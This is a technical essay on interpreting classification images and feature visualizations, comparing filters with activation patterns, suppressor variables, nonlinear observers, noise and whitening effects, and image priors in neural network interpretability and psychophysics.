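Even if we recover a unit's weights perfectly, they may not look like the thing the unit detects. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why this happens with brain recordings. Researchers often train a linear classifier on these recordings to tell two mental states apart, then display its weights as a map of the brain.

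Their simplest example has two recording channels. The first contains the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. The weights have equal magnitude, but only the first channel contains the signal. Haufe and colleagues therefore distinguish an *extraction filter*, the weights that recover a signal from the data, from an *activation pattern*, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

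An uninformative channel can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct class, and the second has almost none (0.04). The best linear classifier nevertheless gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation to 0.92. The second channel helps because the noise in the two channels is correlated. Statisticians call such an input a *suppressor variable*.

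For a single output, Haufe and colleagues showed how to turn a filter w into a pattern a:

a ∝ Σₓw = cov(x, w · x)

Σₓ is the covariance of the data, and the pattern is the covariance of each input with the output. Filter and pattern generally coincide only if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. White noise meets this condition, which is why the ideal template for telling two signals apart in white noise looks like the difference between them. Photographs don't meet it, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A network trained on photographs can use some pixels to cancel irrelevant variation in others. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) suggests lighting, weather and objects that partly cover the target as possible suppressors in image classification.

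### Which pictures show weights and which show patterns

Classification images from white noise show weights. So do gradient maps, SmoothGrad and C-LIME when the unit is linear, and all of them can therefore highlight suppressors. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the size of the effect for two inputs with correlated noise, only the first of which carries information about the class. If the noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, the best classifier has weights in the ratio

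w₂ / w₁ = −c s₁/s₂.

With the variances in their illustrations, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 would make the uninformative input's weight slightly larger than the informative one's. The gradient reproduces both weights, while the activation pattern assigns exactly zero to the uninformative input.

Experiments on handwritten digits by Borji and Lin fit this distinction. They classified each test image by multiplying it by a template for each digit and choosing the digit with the highest total. The average image of each digit shows what the digit looks like, but using these averages as templates got only 63.1% of the digits right, compared with 83.8% for the weights of a linear classifier. The linear classifier's classification images did not resemble digits, whereas those of a small image network often did. Borji and Lin suggest that such networks may extract features in the way human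 vision does. The linear result can be explained without comparing the classifier to human vision, because weights can separate classes without resembling them.

The average of a unit's natural exemplars is closer to a pattern. If the images came from a Gaussian distribution and the unit were linear, the average of the strongly activating images minus the average of all images would be proportional to Σₓw. Reverse correlation gives the same result when the experimenter uses correlated noise and doesn't correct for it. For example, if the noise in neighbouring pixels of the three-pixel unit had a correlation of 0.5, the uncorrected average would be proportional to (3.5, 1.5, −1.5) instead of (3, 1, −2).

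Physiologists treat the effect of stimulus correlations on an estimated filter as an error to remove. *Maximally informative dimensions* simulated a visual neuron's responses to natural images and found that correlations between pixels made the spike-triggered average broader than the neuron's true filter. Multiplying the average by the inverse of the stimulus covariance corrects this blur if the stimuli are Gaussian, but according to the paper, the correction isn't valid for a nonlinear neuron and non-Gaussian stimuli such as photographs.

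Activation maximization can show either a unit's weights or the object's effect on the image, depending on the constraint. Suppose an object changes the coarse component of an image by 1 and the fine component by 0.1, and the background varies independently in the two, with variance 100 in the coarse component and 1 in the fine one. The best linear weights for detecting the object are each change divided by the background variance, or 0.01 and 0.1. With the image length fixed, activation maximization returns a picture dominated by fine detail, although the object's effect is mainly coarse. This may partly explain why unconstrained feature visualizations are full of fine texture. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* gives a related explanation, that gradients often have large fine-scale components while natural images consist mostly of coarse variation.

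If we instead penalize each component in inverse proportion to how much it varies in the background, the constraint becomes xᵀΣ⁻¹x = 1, where Σ is now the background covariance, and the best image is proportional to Σw. In this example that is (1, 0.1), the object's own pattern. An image prior that favours coarse variation therefore cleans up the image and also moves it from the unit's weights toward the pattern that the weights extract.

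### Is a suppressor a false positive?

Many researchers who work on suppressors count any importance given to them as a mistake. Wilming and colleagues tentatively define an important input as one with a statistical association to the target, which rules out suppressors. The definition makes sense for a doctor who wants to know which measurements are related to a disease. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to adjust the reading. An attribution map that highlights age could then mislead the doctor into thinking age is related to the disease.

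The weights, however, are the right description for predicting what a unit will do. In the two-channel example, raising x₂ alone lowers the output, while a stronger heartbeat changes both channels together and leaves the output the same. The filter (1, −1) predicts both results. The pattern (1, 0) can't be used to predict either, because it describes which inputs tend to rise when the output rises.

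In Ahumada's vernier experiment, the observer gave weight to the left-hand line even though it was uninformative, which seems to be a human example of the same effect. Comparing the two lines may have cancelled some of the observer's uncertainty about their position, much as subtracting x₂ cancels the heartbeat. These weights are the most interesting result of the experiment, and it would be a mistake to call them a false positive.

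It is uncertain how often suppressors distort attribution maps in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested many attribution methods on artificial data, and a wide range of them failed to reject suppressors. The paper also says that the size of the problem in real applications is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) introduced PatternLocal, a method for computing patterns locally in nonlinear networks. It starts with the weights from a method such as LIME, then measures how each pixel varies with the weighted sum across training images similar to the one being explained. The paper tested PatternLocal on images of 64 by 64 pixels in which Tetris-like block shapes determined the class. When the background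 noise was smooth, pixels outside the shapes became suppressors.

PatternLocal located the shapes better than the other attribution methods in the nonlinear tests. But when the shapes could move and rotate against smooth noise, two standard edge detectors, which don't use the network at all, did as well or better. A high score on this benchmark is therefore evidence that a map finds the informative part of an image, but much weaker evidence that the network relies on that part. PatternLocal also needs training images that line up with one another, as medical scans often do. Gjølbye and colleagues warn that ordinary photographs may not.

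## What does the picture show when the observer is not linear?

Reverse correlation returns an average gradient, which is the template if the observer is linear. A nonlinear observer's gradient changes from image to image, so the average may not match the gradient for any single image.

Three small units show what can go wrong. Each takes a two-pixel image as input, with pixel values measured as differences from mid-grey. The noise is white and Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and is centred on mid-grey unless stated otherwise. Activation maximization searches among images of length 1.

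### A unit with two templates

The unit f(x) = max(x₁, x₂) has two templates, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and responds to whichever fits the image better. Its gradient is (1, 0) when the first pixel is brighter and (0, 1) when the second is. Each case occurs on half the trials, so reverse correlation returns the average of the two gradients, (0.5, 0.5).

This blend suggests that the unit responds best when both pixels are bright. Scaled to length 1, the blend becomes (0.71, 0.71), which activates the unit only 71% as much as either template alone. With n such templates, the figure is 1/√n, or 10% for a hundred templates.

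Activation maximization finds a real template. If the search starts where the first pixel is brighter, it ends at (1, 0), and otherwise at (0, 1). But neither image indicates that the other template exists.

Psychophysicists meet this problem when an observer is uncertain about the signal. A person looking for a faint spot that could appear in several places may monitor all of them and respond to whichever gives the strongest evidence. The classification image then blends the templates for all those places.

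Sorting the trials more finely can separate the templates. Suppose the two-pixel observer answers "yes" when the brighter pixel exceeds 2, and the experimenter adds a signal of 3 to the first pixel on half the trials. To cause a miss, the noise has to lower the first pixel by more than 1, while the second pixel only has to stay below 2. The average noise on misses is therefore

(−1.53, −0.06),

a clear negative image of the template for the place where the signal appeared. When there is no signal, either pixel can cause a false alarm, and the average noise on false alarms is the blend (1.17, 1.17).

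The contrast between misses and false alarms is greater when the observer monitors more positions. If an observer monitors 100 pixels with a criterion of 3.5 and the signal is 4.5, the average on misses is still −1.53 at the signal's position, but the average on false alarms is only about 0.04 at each of the 100 positions. In a real experiment, the false-alarm average would probably look blank, which could explain why Conrey and Gold found no image of the stripes that observers wrongly reported.

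Tjan and Nandy based a method on this difference in 2006. They use a "clamped signal", which is strong enough to restrict the observer to one template, and examine the noise that masked it on error trials. According to *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise*, the method worked well in various detection and discrimination tasks where the target's position was uncertain.

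Gold, Cohen and Shiffrin, in *Visual noise reveals category representations*, used a similar comparison to count templates. A white square appeared in noise at one of four places, and people reported whether it was above or below the centre of the screen. An observer could use one template for "above", with both upper squares light, or separate templates for upper left and upper right. In simulations, the single-template observer gave both upper places the same weight wherever the square had appeared, while the observer with separate templates gave about 2.5 times as much weight to the place that had contained the square.

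Four people, who each completed 4,000 trials, also had a ratio of about 2.5. The two models strongly predicted opposite answers on 135 of their trials, and on 113 of those, people gave the answer predicted by the model with separate templates.

A second task asked people to classify striped patterns as coarse or fine while the tilt varied. The classification images again depended on which tilt had appeared, which rules out a single template for each answer. But the model with separate templates predicted individual answers only slightly better than the single-template model. It also predicted that a much wider range of stripe widths and tilts would influence people than actually did. Comparing the averages can therefore fail to identify the right nonlinear model even when it rules out a single template.

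### When the average is zero

The unit f(x) = (x₁ − x₂)² squares the match between its template, w = (1, −1), and the image, so it responds to an edge between the two pixels whichever side is brighter. Any noise field is as likely as the same field with its signs reversed, and both produce the same activation, so they cancel and reverse correlation returns (0, 0). *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) gives the usual example from physiology, the energy model of complex cells in the visual cortex. This model adds the squared outputs of two filters, and its spike-triggered average is zero.

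The template is still recoverable from pairs of pixels. Instead of multiplying the activation by each pixel's noise, the researcher multiplies it by the product of the noise in two pixels, including each pixel with itself:

M = E[f(x)(xxᵀ − σ²I)] / σ⁴

The term σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, removes the products expected by chance. Applying Stein's lemma twice shows that M is the average of the unit's matrix of second derivatives. For this unit, M has the rows (2, −2) and (−2, 2). The negative entries mean that the unit responds more when one pixel is lighter than grey and the other is darker.

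The researcher extracts a template from M by finding the matrix's eigenvectors, the directions that it stretches without turning. Here, only the direction (0.71, −0.71) has a nonzero stretch, and it is w scaled to length 1. The vector (−0.71, 0.71) describes the same direction, so the method recovers the template only up to its sign. Activation maximization returns one of these two images, depending on where the search starts. A search that starts from uniform grey stays there because the gradient at that point is zero.

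Centring the noise on a different image can also restore the first-order picture. The average gradient is (2, −2) around the image (1, 0) and (−2, 2) around (0, 1). Each gradient shows an edge, but an experimenter who used both images as signals and added the results would get a blank picture.

Physiologists use a version of the second-order method called *spike-triggered covariance*, which compares the variance of the stimuli that preceded spikes with the variance of all the stimuli, in every direction of stimulus space. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 1, any direction that doesn't affect the cell still has a variance of 1 among the stimuli that preceded spikes. Samengo and Gollisch prove results of this kind by symmetry. If we reverse a stimulus along an irrelevant direction, the new stimulus is as likely as the old one and produces a spike with the same probability. The two stimuli's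 contributions to the covariance between this direction and any other therefore cancel. In one of their simulations, 5,000 spikes were enough to recover both of a cell's filters accurately.

The covariance can miss a relevant direction if the variance along it stays at 1. This occurs with Gaussian stimuli when the firing probability is an exponential function of the filter's output, which shifts the average stimulus before a spike without changing the spread. Samengo and Gollisch therefore recommend also including the spike-triggered average. In real data, the variances also scatter around 1 by chance, so researchers need a statistical test to decide which ones truly differ from 1.

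Even a perfect second-order analysis may not return the templates. For max(x₁, x₂), the ordinary average points along (1, 1), and the second-order analysis gives (1, −1). These directions span the plane that contains the templates (1, 0) and (0, 1), but neither is a template. *Construction of Direction Selectivity through Local Energy Computations in Primary Visual Cortex* compared two sets of filters that span the same space, one from spike-triggered covariance and one confined to small regions. The two sets predicted the cells' spikes equally well, so choosing between them requires some other reason, such as which filters a cell could plausibly receive as inputs.

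Another obstacle is that estimating M takes many more trials than estimating the ordinary average. For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the average has 4,096 weights to estimate, while M has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

### Gain control

Many neurons respond less to a pattern when other patterns accompany it. Models of *gain control* produce this effect by dividing the response to one pattern by a measure of the total contrast. A two-pixel version is

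f(x) = x₁ / √(1 + x₁² + x₂²),

where x₂ stands for the surroundings. When x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the activation is 0.71. Raising x₂ to 3 reduces it to 0.30.

None of the methods used so far reveals this around grey. Brightening or darkening the second pixel reduces the response by the same amount, so the average gradient is a multiple of (1, 0). The second-order matrix is zero, because reversing the sign of every pixel reverses the activation but leaves the products of pixel pairs unchanged. Activation maximization returns (1, 0) and leaves the surroundings grey.

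| Unit | Average around grey | Second-order direction around grey | Activation maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | (0.5, 0.5) | ±(0.71, −0.71) | (1, 0) or (0, 1) |
| (x₁ − x₂)² | (0, 0) | ±(0.71, −0.71) | ±(0.71, −0.71) |
| x₁ / √(1 + x₁² + x₂²) | multiple of (1, 0) | none | (1, 0) |

A linear unit with the template (1, 0) would also produce the bottom row. The two units give different results only around other images. With weak noise centred on (1, 1), reverse correlation returns a multiple of (2, −1), and the surroundings seem to inhibit the unit, whereas around (1, −1) it returns a multiple of (2, 1), and the surroundings seem to excite the unit. Neither picture is right in general, because the unit has no fixed weight for the surroundings.

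Good predictions from a gain control model also do not always show that a cell uses gain control. *Divisive suppression explains high-precision firing and contrast adaptation in retinal ganglion cells* compared two models of the currents entering 13 retinal cells. One used gain control, and the other combined two filters from a covariance analysis through a flexible nonlinear function. The covariance model predicted the currents nearly as well, although it contains no explicit division.

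### The same target in four kinds of noise

A *linear-nonlinear model* computes a single weighted sum of the stimulus and passes it through one fixed nonlinear function. The linear observer with a criterion is one such model. In *The Elementary Operations of Human Vision Are Not Reducible to Template-Matching*, Neri (2015) collected 269,700 trials to test whether a linear-nonlinear model could describe human observers in conditions chosen to favour it.

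The target was a small patch of vertical stripes that faded out towards its edges. On each trial, people saw two noisy displays for 80 milliseconds each and reported which contained the target. Ten people did the detection task, in which the other display contained only noise. Five of them also did a discrimination task, in which the other display contained a horizontal patch. To encourage people to match the displays against a template, Neri showed noise-free copies of the target above and below each noisy display, told people to use them, and gave feedback after every answer.

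Detection trials used four kinds of noise:

- independent noise in every pixel
- vertical lines of random brightness
- twelve overlapping patches at different orientations, each with a random contrast
- twelve overlapping patches with stripes of different widths, each with a random contrast

Neri mixed the kinds of noise at random, so people didn't know which would come next. In pixel noise, the classification image showed vertical stripes like the target's. In orientation noise, it had a peak at vertical and an equally deep trough at horizontal, so contrast in the horizontal patch counted against the target.

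Each kind of noise, taken alone, gave results consistent with a linear-nonlinear model. Such a model predicts that noise from displays with and without the target will give the same image, and Neri found no measurable difference between the two. This result was more linear than usual, since Neri reports that the two images differed in earlier studies at least as often as they agreed. Neri also found no structure in the second-order analysis, but for pixel noise this analysis tested only the variance of each pixel, because the full matrix had too many entries to estimate.

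The models also did reasonably well at predicting performance. People were slightly more efficient overall than their classification images predicted, a small discrepancy that Neri could not explain. For individual answers, Neri compared each model's agreement with a person to the person's agreement with themselves when the same stimuli came round again. If people repeat a proportion x of their answers, the best possible model should agree with them on a proportion between x and

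(1 + √(2x − 1)) / 2.

For someone who repeats two-thirds of their answers, the highest agreement a model could reach is somewhere between 67% and 79%. The models' agreement fell about midway in that range. They may therefore predict as well as any model could, but we can't be sure, because nobody knows exactly where the maximum lies for a given person.

Neri then looked for a single model that could produce all the classification images. A template of vertical stripes accounted for the images from pixel noise and line noise, but it gave no weight to horizontal patches, so it couldn't produce the trough found with orientation noise. Applying any nonlinear function after the weighted sum can't fix this. Subtracting a horizontal template from the vertical one would produce the trough, but the pixel-noise image would also have shown horizontal stripes, and it didn't. A model that squared the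 match with each template before subtracting also produced the trough, but its pixel-noise image was nearly blank.

Gain control accounted for all four. With a for the stimulus's match with the vertical patch and b for its match with the horizontal one, the response is

r = a / √(a² + b²).

This model, which has no adjustable parameters, explained on average 94% of the variance in the combined classification images for line, orientation and stripe-width noise. It explained only 27% for pixel noise, which Neri attributes to the large measurement error in an image with so many pixels.

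The gradient of r explains why the type of noise mattered. A small change in a alters the response in proportion to b², and a small change in b alters it in proportion to −ab. In pixel noise during the detection task, b is negative as often as positive, so its effects cancel and horizontal stripes don't appear in the image. In orientation noise, every patch had positive average contrast (about 3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7%), so a and b are both positive and similar in size, and their weights are nearly equal and opposite.

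The missing horizontal stripes are a reason to reject the subtraction model, even though the image is so noisy. To produce a trough as deep as the peak, the horizontal template would have to be as strong as the vertical one, which was clearly visible. A further experiment suggests that the method could have detected even a weaker horizontal template. Neri added noise-free horizontal patches on either side of the display in the discrimination task and tested six people. The pixel-noise images of all five newcomers contained a horizontal component, about half as strong as the vertical one in the combined data. The sixth person, who had done the original discrimination task, didn't show the effect.

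The added patches were identical on every trial, so they gave no information about the right answer. But people failed the linearity tests when the patches were present, because the images from displays with and without the target now differed. A version of the gain-control model reproduced the overall images in this experiment, but not that difference.

Neri also ran the linearity tests on simulated answers from the original gain-control model, which passed under all four kinds of noise. A pass therefore shows only that a linear-nonlinear model adequately summarizes the responses to the noise used in the test. The observer may still be nonlinear, even for that noise, and a researcher who changes the noise has to run the tests again.

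Changing the contrast can have the same effect. In *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations*, Neri (2018) had people judge the brightness of the middle bar in a row of 13, over 614,050 trials. Their vision was surprisingly linear at high contrast and markedly nonlinear at low contrast. Neri proposes a mixture of linear and energy-like units, with gain control setting the balance between them. *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty predicted by a normalized template-matching observer* also uses gain control, in the form of normalization added to a template matcher, to explain how people detect targets when they don't know the contrast in advance.

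### How the decision affects the picture

Even an observer with fixed linear weights can produce a misleading classification image because of how they reach a decision. When a stimulus changes over time, people often accumulate evidence until it reaches an upper or lower bound, and then stop. Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, proved that in the simplest version of this process, the expected classification image at time t is

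K(t) = (2σ²/B) w(t).

Here w(t) is the weight the observer gives to the stimulus at time t, σ² is the variance of the stimulus and B is the height of the bound. The image has the right shape, but its size depends on the observer's caution. An observer who waits for twice as much evidence has an image half as large, even with the same weights.

The proof assumes that the observer responds the instant the evidence reaches the bound. If the experimenter shows the stimulus for a fixed time, people may decide before it ends. Anything shown after the decision can't influence the answer, so the apparent weight of the later part of the stimulus declines. If people respond when ready, a variable delay still separates the decision from the movement that reports it. The stimulus shown during this delay can't affect the decision either, so the average again declines.

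In the first of two experiments, 13 people judged the direction of moving dots and looked towards one of two targets as soon as they decided. Okazawa and colleagues fitted a model with constant weights to the answers and reaction times, then used it to predict the classification image. The prediction explained 57% of the variance in the image, including its changes over time.

In the second experiment, nine people watched a face whose eyes, nose and mouth varied independently, and judged which of two other faces it resembled more. The eyes had the most influence, and the classification images for all three features declined gradually. A model with constant weights explained 74% of the variance. Allowing the weights to change over time didn't significantly improve the fit in either experiment.

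Given these results, constant weights are a good explanation of the declining images, but the images alone could not have shown this. In simulations, different decision processes with the same constant weights produced images that rose, fell or stayed flat. Okazawa and colleagues also point out that changing weights could produce a flat image if the decision process happened to cancel their effect. Reaction times help to separate these possibilities because they respond differently to changes in the weights and changes in the decision process.

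Image classifiers have no reaction times of this kind, but they usually have a last step that turns category scores into probabilities. With two categories, whose scores are s₁ and s₂, the probability of the first is

p = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)),

and its gradient is p(1 − p)(∇s₁ − ∇s₂). If the categories are "dog" and "wolf", a gradient map for the probability of "dog" therefore mixes evidence for a dog with evidence against a wolf, while a map for the score of "dog" does not. The factor p(1 − p) also shrinks the map when the network is confident. At a probability of 99%, the gradient is about 25 times smaller than it would be at 50%, for the same score gradients.

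### Units with several preferred patterns

The two-pixel units resemble parts of real image networks. Many networks contain max-pooling layers, which pass on the largest of several neighbouring activations. A later unit can respond to an edge of either polarity by adding the outputs of two units that have opposite weights and replace negative totals with zero. GoogLeNet also has layers that divide each activation by a quantity computed from other channels at the same position, which is a form of gain control.

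A unit's preferred patterns may be related. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune give the example of a unit for the category "grocery store", which should respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front. The patterns may also be unrelated. Olah and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to two types of animal face and to the bodies of cars. Researchers call such units *polysemantic*. Averaging this unit's natural exemplars would blend animals with cars, much as reverse correlation blends the templates of max(x₁, x₂). A single feature visualization, however, could show only the animals or only the cars.

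Repeating the search from random starts can find a pattern only if some starts lead to it. Suppose a unit has two preferred patterns, and only 10% of the starts lead to one of them. Erhan and colleagues used nine runs for each unit, which would leave a 39% chance of missing that pattern. Agreement between the nine runs is therefore weak evidence that the unit has only one pattern. Reducing the chance of a miss below 5% would take 29 runs.

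Nguyen and colleagues choose the starting images more deliberately. They sort the photographs that activate a unit into groups of similar images and start a search from each group's average. This resembles Tjan and Nandy's use of a strong signal, because each starting image favours one of the unit's patterns. But the method can find only patterns that occur in the collection of photographs.

Olah and colleagues instead generate several images together and add a penalty for similarity between them. This can reveal patterns that no photograph in the collection contains, but they warn that the penalty can introduce artefacts or separate the images in unnatural ways. The penalty can also make a unit with one template look as if it had two. With the linear unit f(x) = 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, for example, if the penalty forces two images to be at right angles, the search could return (1, 0) and (0, 1),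 the same pair it would return for max(x₁, x₂).

The activations distinguish these two units. Each image activates the linear unit to 71% of its maximum and the max unit to 100%. An equal blend of the two images, scaled to length 1, activates the linear unit to 100% and the max unit to 71%. Researchers could test a real network the same way by blending two diverse visualizations and measuring the unit's activation. If the blend activates the unit more than either image does, the images may be parts of one pattern. A drop is harder to interpret, because blending two complicated pictures can destroy the details in each that activate the unit.

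Making more images of this kind doesn't reveal gain control, because every search removes whatever suppresses the unit. For the gain-control unit, all the runs would end at (1, 0). To detect the suppression, a researcher would have to add other patterns to the finished image and see whether the activation falls.

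## How far does the result depend on the noise or image prior that the researcher chooses?

Unsuitable noise can produce a misleading picture even when the observer has a single template. For a linear-nonlinear system, the average noise points along the template if the noise is *spherically symmetric*, meaning that all noise fields of the same length are equally probable. Gaussian white noise meets this condition, as do noise fields that all have the same length and point in random directions.

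The symmetry argument that Samengo and Gollisch use for the covariance also works for the average. Reversing the part of a noise field that is perpendicular to the template changes neither the field's length nor its match with the template. The original field and its mirror image therefore have equal weight in the average, and their perpendicular parts cancel. This leaves an average that lies along the template, unless it is zero.

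An experimenter can easily break this condition. Suppose each of two pixels is either light (1) or dark (−1) at random, and an observer with the template (2, 1) and no internal noise answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. The four possible noise fields give sums of 3, 1, −1 and −3, so the first pixel determines every answer. The average noise for "yes" minus the average for "no" is (2, 0), so the second pixel appears to have no weight. More trials won't correct this error, but it shrinks if the observer has internal noise or spreads similar weights over many pixels, because no single pixel then determines the answer.

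Second-order methods need more care. In one of Samengo and Gollisch's simulations, the noise was spherically symmetric but not Gaussian, and the variance along the irrelevant directions was about 0.8 instead of 1. A researcher who treated any variance other than 1 as a sign of relevance would have mistaken all of these directions for relevant ones. But the variance was the same along every irrelevant direction, so the researcher could have found the relevant directions by looking for those where it differed.

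### Correlated noise and natural stimuli

Researchers correct for correlated noise by *whitening*, which means multiplying the average by the inverse of the noise covariance. This has the same effect as first transforming the stimuli into white noise.

We can see what whitening does by describing the noise as a sum of uncorrelated patterns, its principal components. If m is the average noise along one component and v is the variance of the noise along it, the corrected weight is

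m / v.

The random error in m is roughly proportional to √v, so the error in the corrected weight is proportional to 1/√v. Suppose the coarse component of the noise has a variance of 100 and the fine component has a variance of 1. Before the correction, the coarse component has ten times the error of the fine one, and afterwards the ratio is reversed. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) reports that the variances in natural stimuli can differ by several orders of magnitude. Errors in the components that vary least can then dominate the whole estimate.

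In *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise*, Abbey, Samuelson and colleagues (2023) asked six people to choose which of two simulated lung scans showed a malignant lesion. The researchers smoothed the scans with filters of different strengths. The classification images were noisiest for the strongest filters, because computing the images involves dividing by the noise power, and those filters had left almost none at fine scales.

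Whitening removes one bias, but in practice it often requires an assumption that introduces another. One option is to discard the components with the lowest variance, which also removes any fine detail in the template. Another is to add a penalty, but Calabrese, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Generalized Linear Model for Estimating Spectrotemporal Receptive Fields* that a penalty is itself a prior and can bias the estimate.

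Natural stimuli also usually have asymmetric intensities, a problem that whitening can't correct. A scene might have many dim points and a few very bright ones. Lesica and colleagues simulated a neuron that weighted two successive brightness values by 0.3 and −0.15 and responded only when the sum was positive. They drew each value independently from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Because the values were uncorrelated and equally variable, whitening had no effect, and the estimate was still wrong. When such values have a mean of zero, the expected average has its two weights in the ratio 11:−2 instead of the true 2:−1, so the second weight, relative to the first, is little more than a third of its proper size.

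Lesica and colleagues compare this error to testing which eye drives a neuron while stimulating one eye more often than the other. They correct for it by giving less weight to stimuli that are more common than others of the same length. This worked in the simulation, but it requires estimating how probable each stimulus is. They expect the correction to become less effective as the number of values in each stimulus grows, and an image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096.

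Fitting a model of the responses avoids the need for symmetry, if the model is right. Calabrese and colleagues recorded from 169 neurons in the auditory midbrain of zebra finches while playing birdsong and an artificial noise with a similar range of frequencies. They estimated each neuron's template once from song and once from noise. The two templates agreed better when they came from a fitted model than when they were whitened averages, so some of the disagreement between the averages must have come from the method of estimation. The model's penalty, which favoured templates with few nonzero weights, could have increased the agreement artificially. But the model also predicted responses to new sounds better, which a penalty that merely made the templates look alike would not have achieved.

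### Does the noise change the observer?

The noise can also change what the observer does. A person who sees only coarse, cloudy noise may start to rely on fine detail, which would change the template itself.

To look for such changes, Conrey and Gold compared white noise with two kinds of low-pass noise, in which coarse variations dominate. To avoid the bias from correlations, they calculated the classification images from the white noise fields before filtering. People were more efficient at judging the tilt of the stripes in one kind of low-pass noise than in white noise (about 13% against 5.5%), and the classification images looked different. For the cube and the truncated pyramid, the low-pass images contained long curved lines that seemed to follow the objects' edges.

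Conrey and Gold considered these differences consistent with a change of strategy. However, the linear template predicted efficiency very poorly in low-pass noise, and they warn that nonlinear processes make the differences "quite difficult to interpret". A fixed nonlinear observer can also produce different images in different types of noise, as Neri's gain-control model did with four. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether people changed their strategy.

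Abbey and colleagues could separate a change in the stimuli from a change in the observer by calculating the classification image twice. The usual calculation, with the filtered noise, estimates the observer's weights for the filtered scan. Repeating it with the unfiltered noise estimates the combined weights that the filter and observer give the original scan. Suppose a filter halves the fine component of every scan. An observer who still weights the coarse and fine components equally has weights of (1, 1) for the filtered scan, and the combined weights are (1, 0.5). If the observer doubles the fine weight to compensate, the observer's weights become (1, 2) and the combined weights are (1, 1).

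The usual images showed that, as the filter became stronger, people gave more weight to fine detail in the pixels they saw. The recalculated images showed that this change largely undid the filter, so people's use of the underlying scan stayed roughly constant, although some differences remained.

A network with fixed weights computes the same function throughout a test, so if the image estimated from its responses changes with the noise, the cause must be the estimation method or the network's nonlinearity.

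### Base faces and image generators

Early studies that used only noise needed thousands of trials from each participant, according to *A data-driven, hyper-realistic method for visualizing individual mental representations of faces* (Albohn, Uddenberg and Todorov, 2022). Laying the noise over a blurred face reduced the number to several hundred. The blurred face shows participants where the eyes and mouth are, so their choices are more consistent.

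Using a base face also guarantees that the result will look like a face. The experiment measures only the changes to the base, and viewers can't easily separate these from the base itself. If the base face is young and clean-shaven, the "trustworthy" face and the "dominant" face will probably both look fairly young and clean-shaven.

Albohn and colleagues replace the noise with StyleGAN, a program that learned from photographs to turn a list of numbers into a realistic face. The participant judges these faces, and the researcher works out which changes to the numbers go with which judgements. They argue that more realistic faces will lead to better judgements, and cite evidence that people process computer-generated faces less well than real ones. But StyleGAN produces realistic faces whatever the participant has in mind, so the realism of the final portrait isn't evidence that the portrait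 is accurate.

A generator can even reverse the sign of a weight. Take the linear unit with the weights (3, 1, −2), and a generator that always gives the second and third pixels the same value. Every image it produces has the form (a, b, b), and the unit's response is

3a + b − 2b = 3a − b.

An experimenter who varies a and b will correctly find that raising b lowers the response, and will display an image in which the second and third pixels are both dark. Yet the unit responds more when the second pixel alone is brighter. The picture predicts the response to every image the generator can make, but may be wrong about others. With faces, b might correspond to a smile that the generator always combines with raised cheeks.

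Brain decoding, which tries to reconstruct what a person saw or imagined from brain activity, has the same problem in a more extreme form. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) warns that a powerful generator can produce a realistic picture of the right category from very little information. As the contribution of the brain data falls to zero, the output becomes the generator's typical picture of that category. The review describes testing the generator alone by giving it the true features of a known image and checking whether it reproduces that image. If it doesn't, reading the brain data more accurately can't make up for the loss.

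### Image priors in feature visualization

In feature visualization, the usual way to add a prior is to subtract a penalty from the activation:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here R(x) is large for images that look unnatural, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for R is the total difference between neighbouring pixels. This removes meaningless texture, but Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that it also suppresses genuine fine features such as edges. Smoothness penalties are still in use. For example, *SALVE* (2025) combines one with random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, which favour images that activate the unit even when slightly altered.

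Olah and colleagues used a *Fourier parameterization*, which describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. The program adjusts the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels and multiplies the coarse ones by a larger factor, so that they build up faster. If the factor for a wave is c, a step changes that wave in the image by c² times its gradient. Recall the object whose effect on an image was 1 in the coarse component and 0.1 in the fine one, and whose best detector had the weights 0.01 and 0.1. With factors of 10 and 1, the first step goes in the direction

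(100 × 0.01, 1 × 0.1) = (1, 0.1),

which is the object's own pattern. A search over pixels would have started in the direction of the weights. The parameterization doesn't rule out any image, though, so fine texture can still accumulate over many steps. Fel and colleagues measured this in a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. Averaged over 1,000 categories, its Fourier visualizations had far more fine-scale energy than photographs do.

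Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, removes this freedom. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each wave's magnitude to its average in natural photographs and lets the search change only the phases. They chose this division because people recognize objects mainly from phase.

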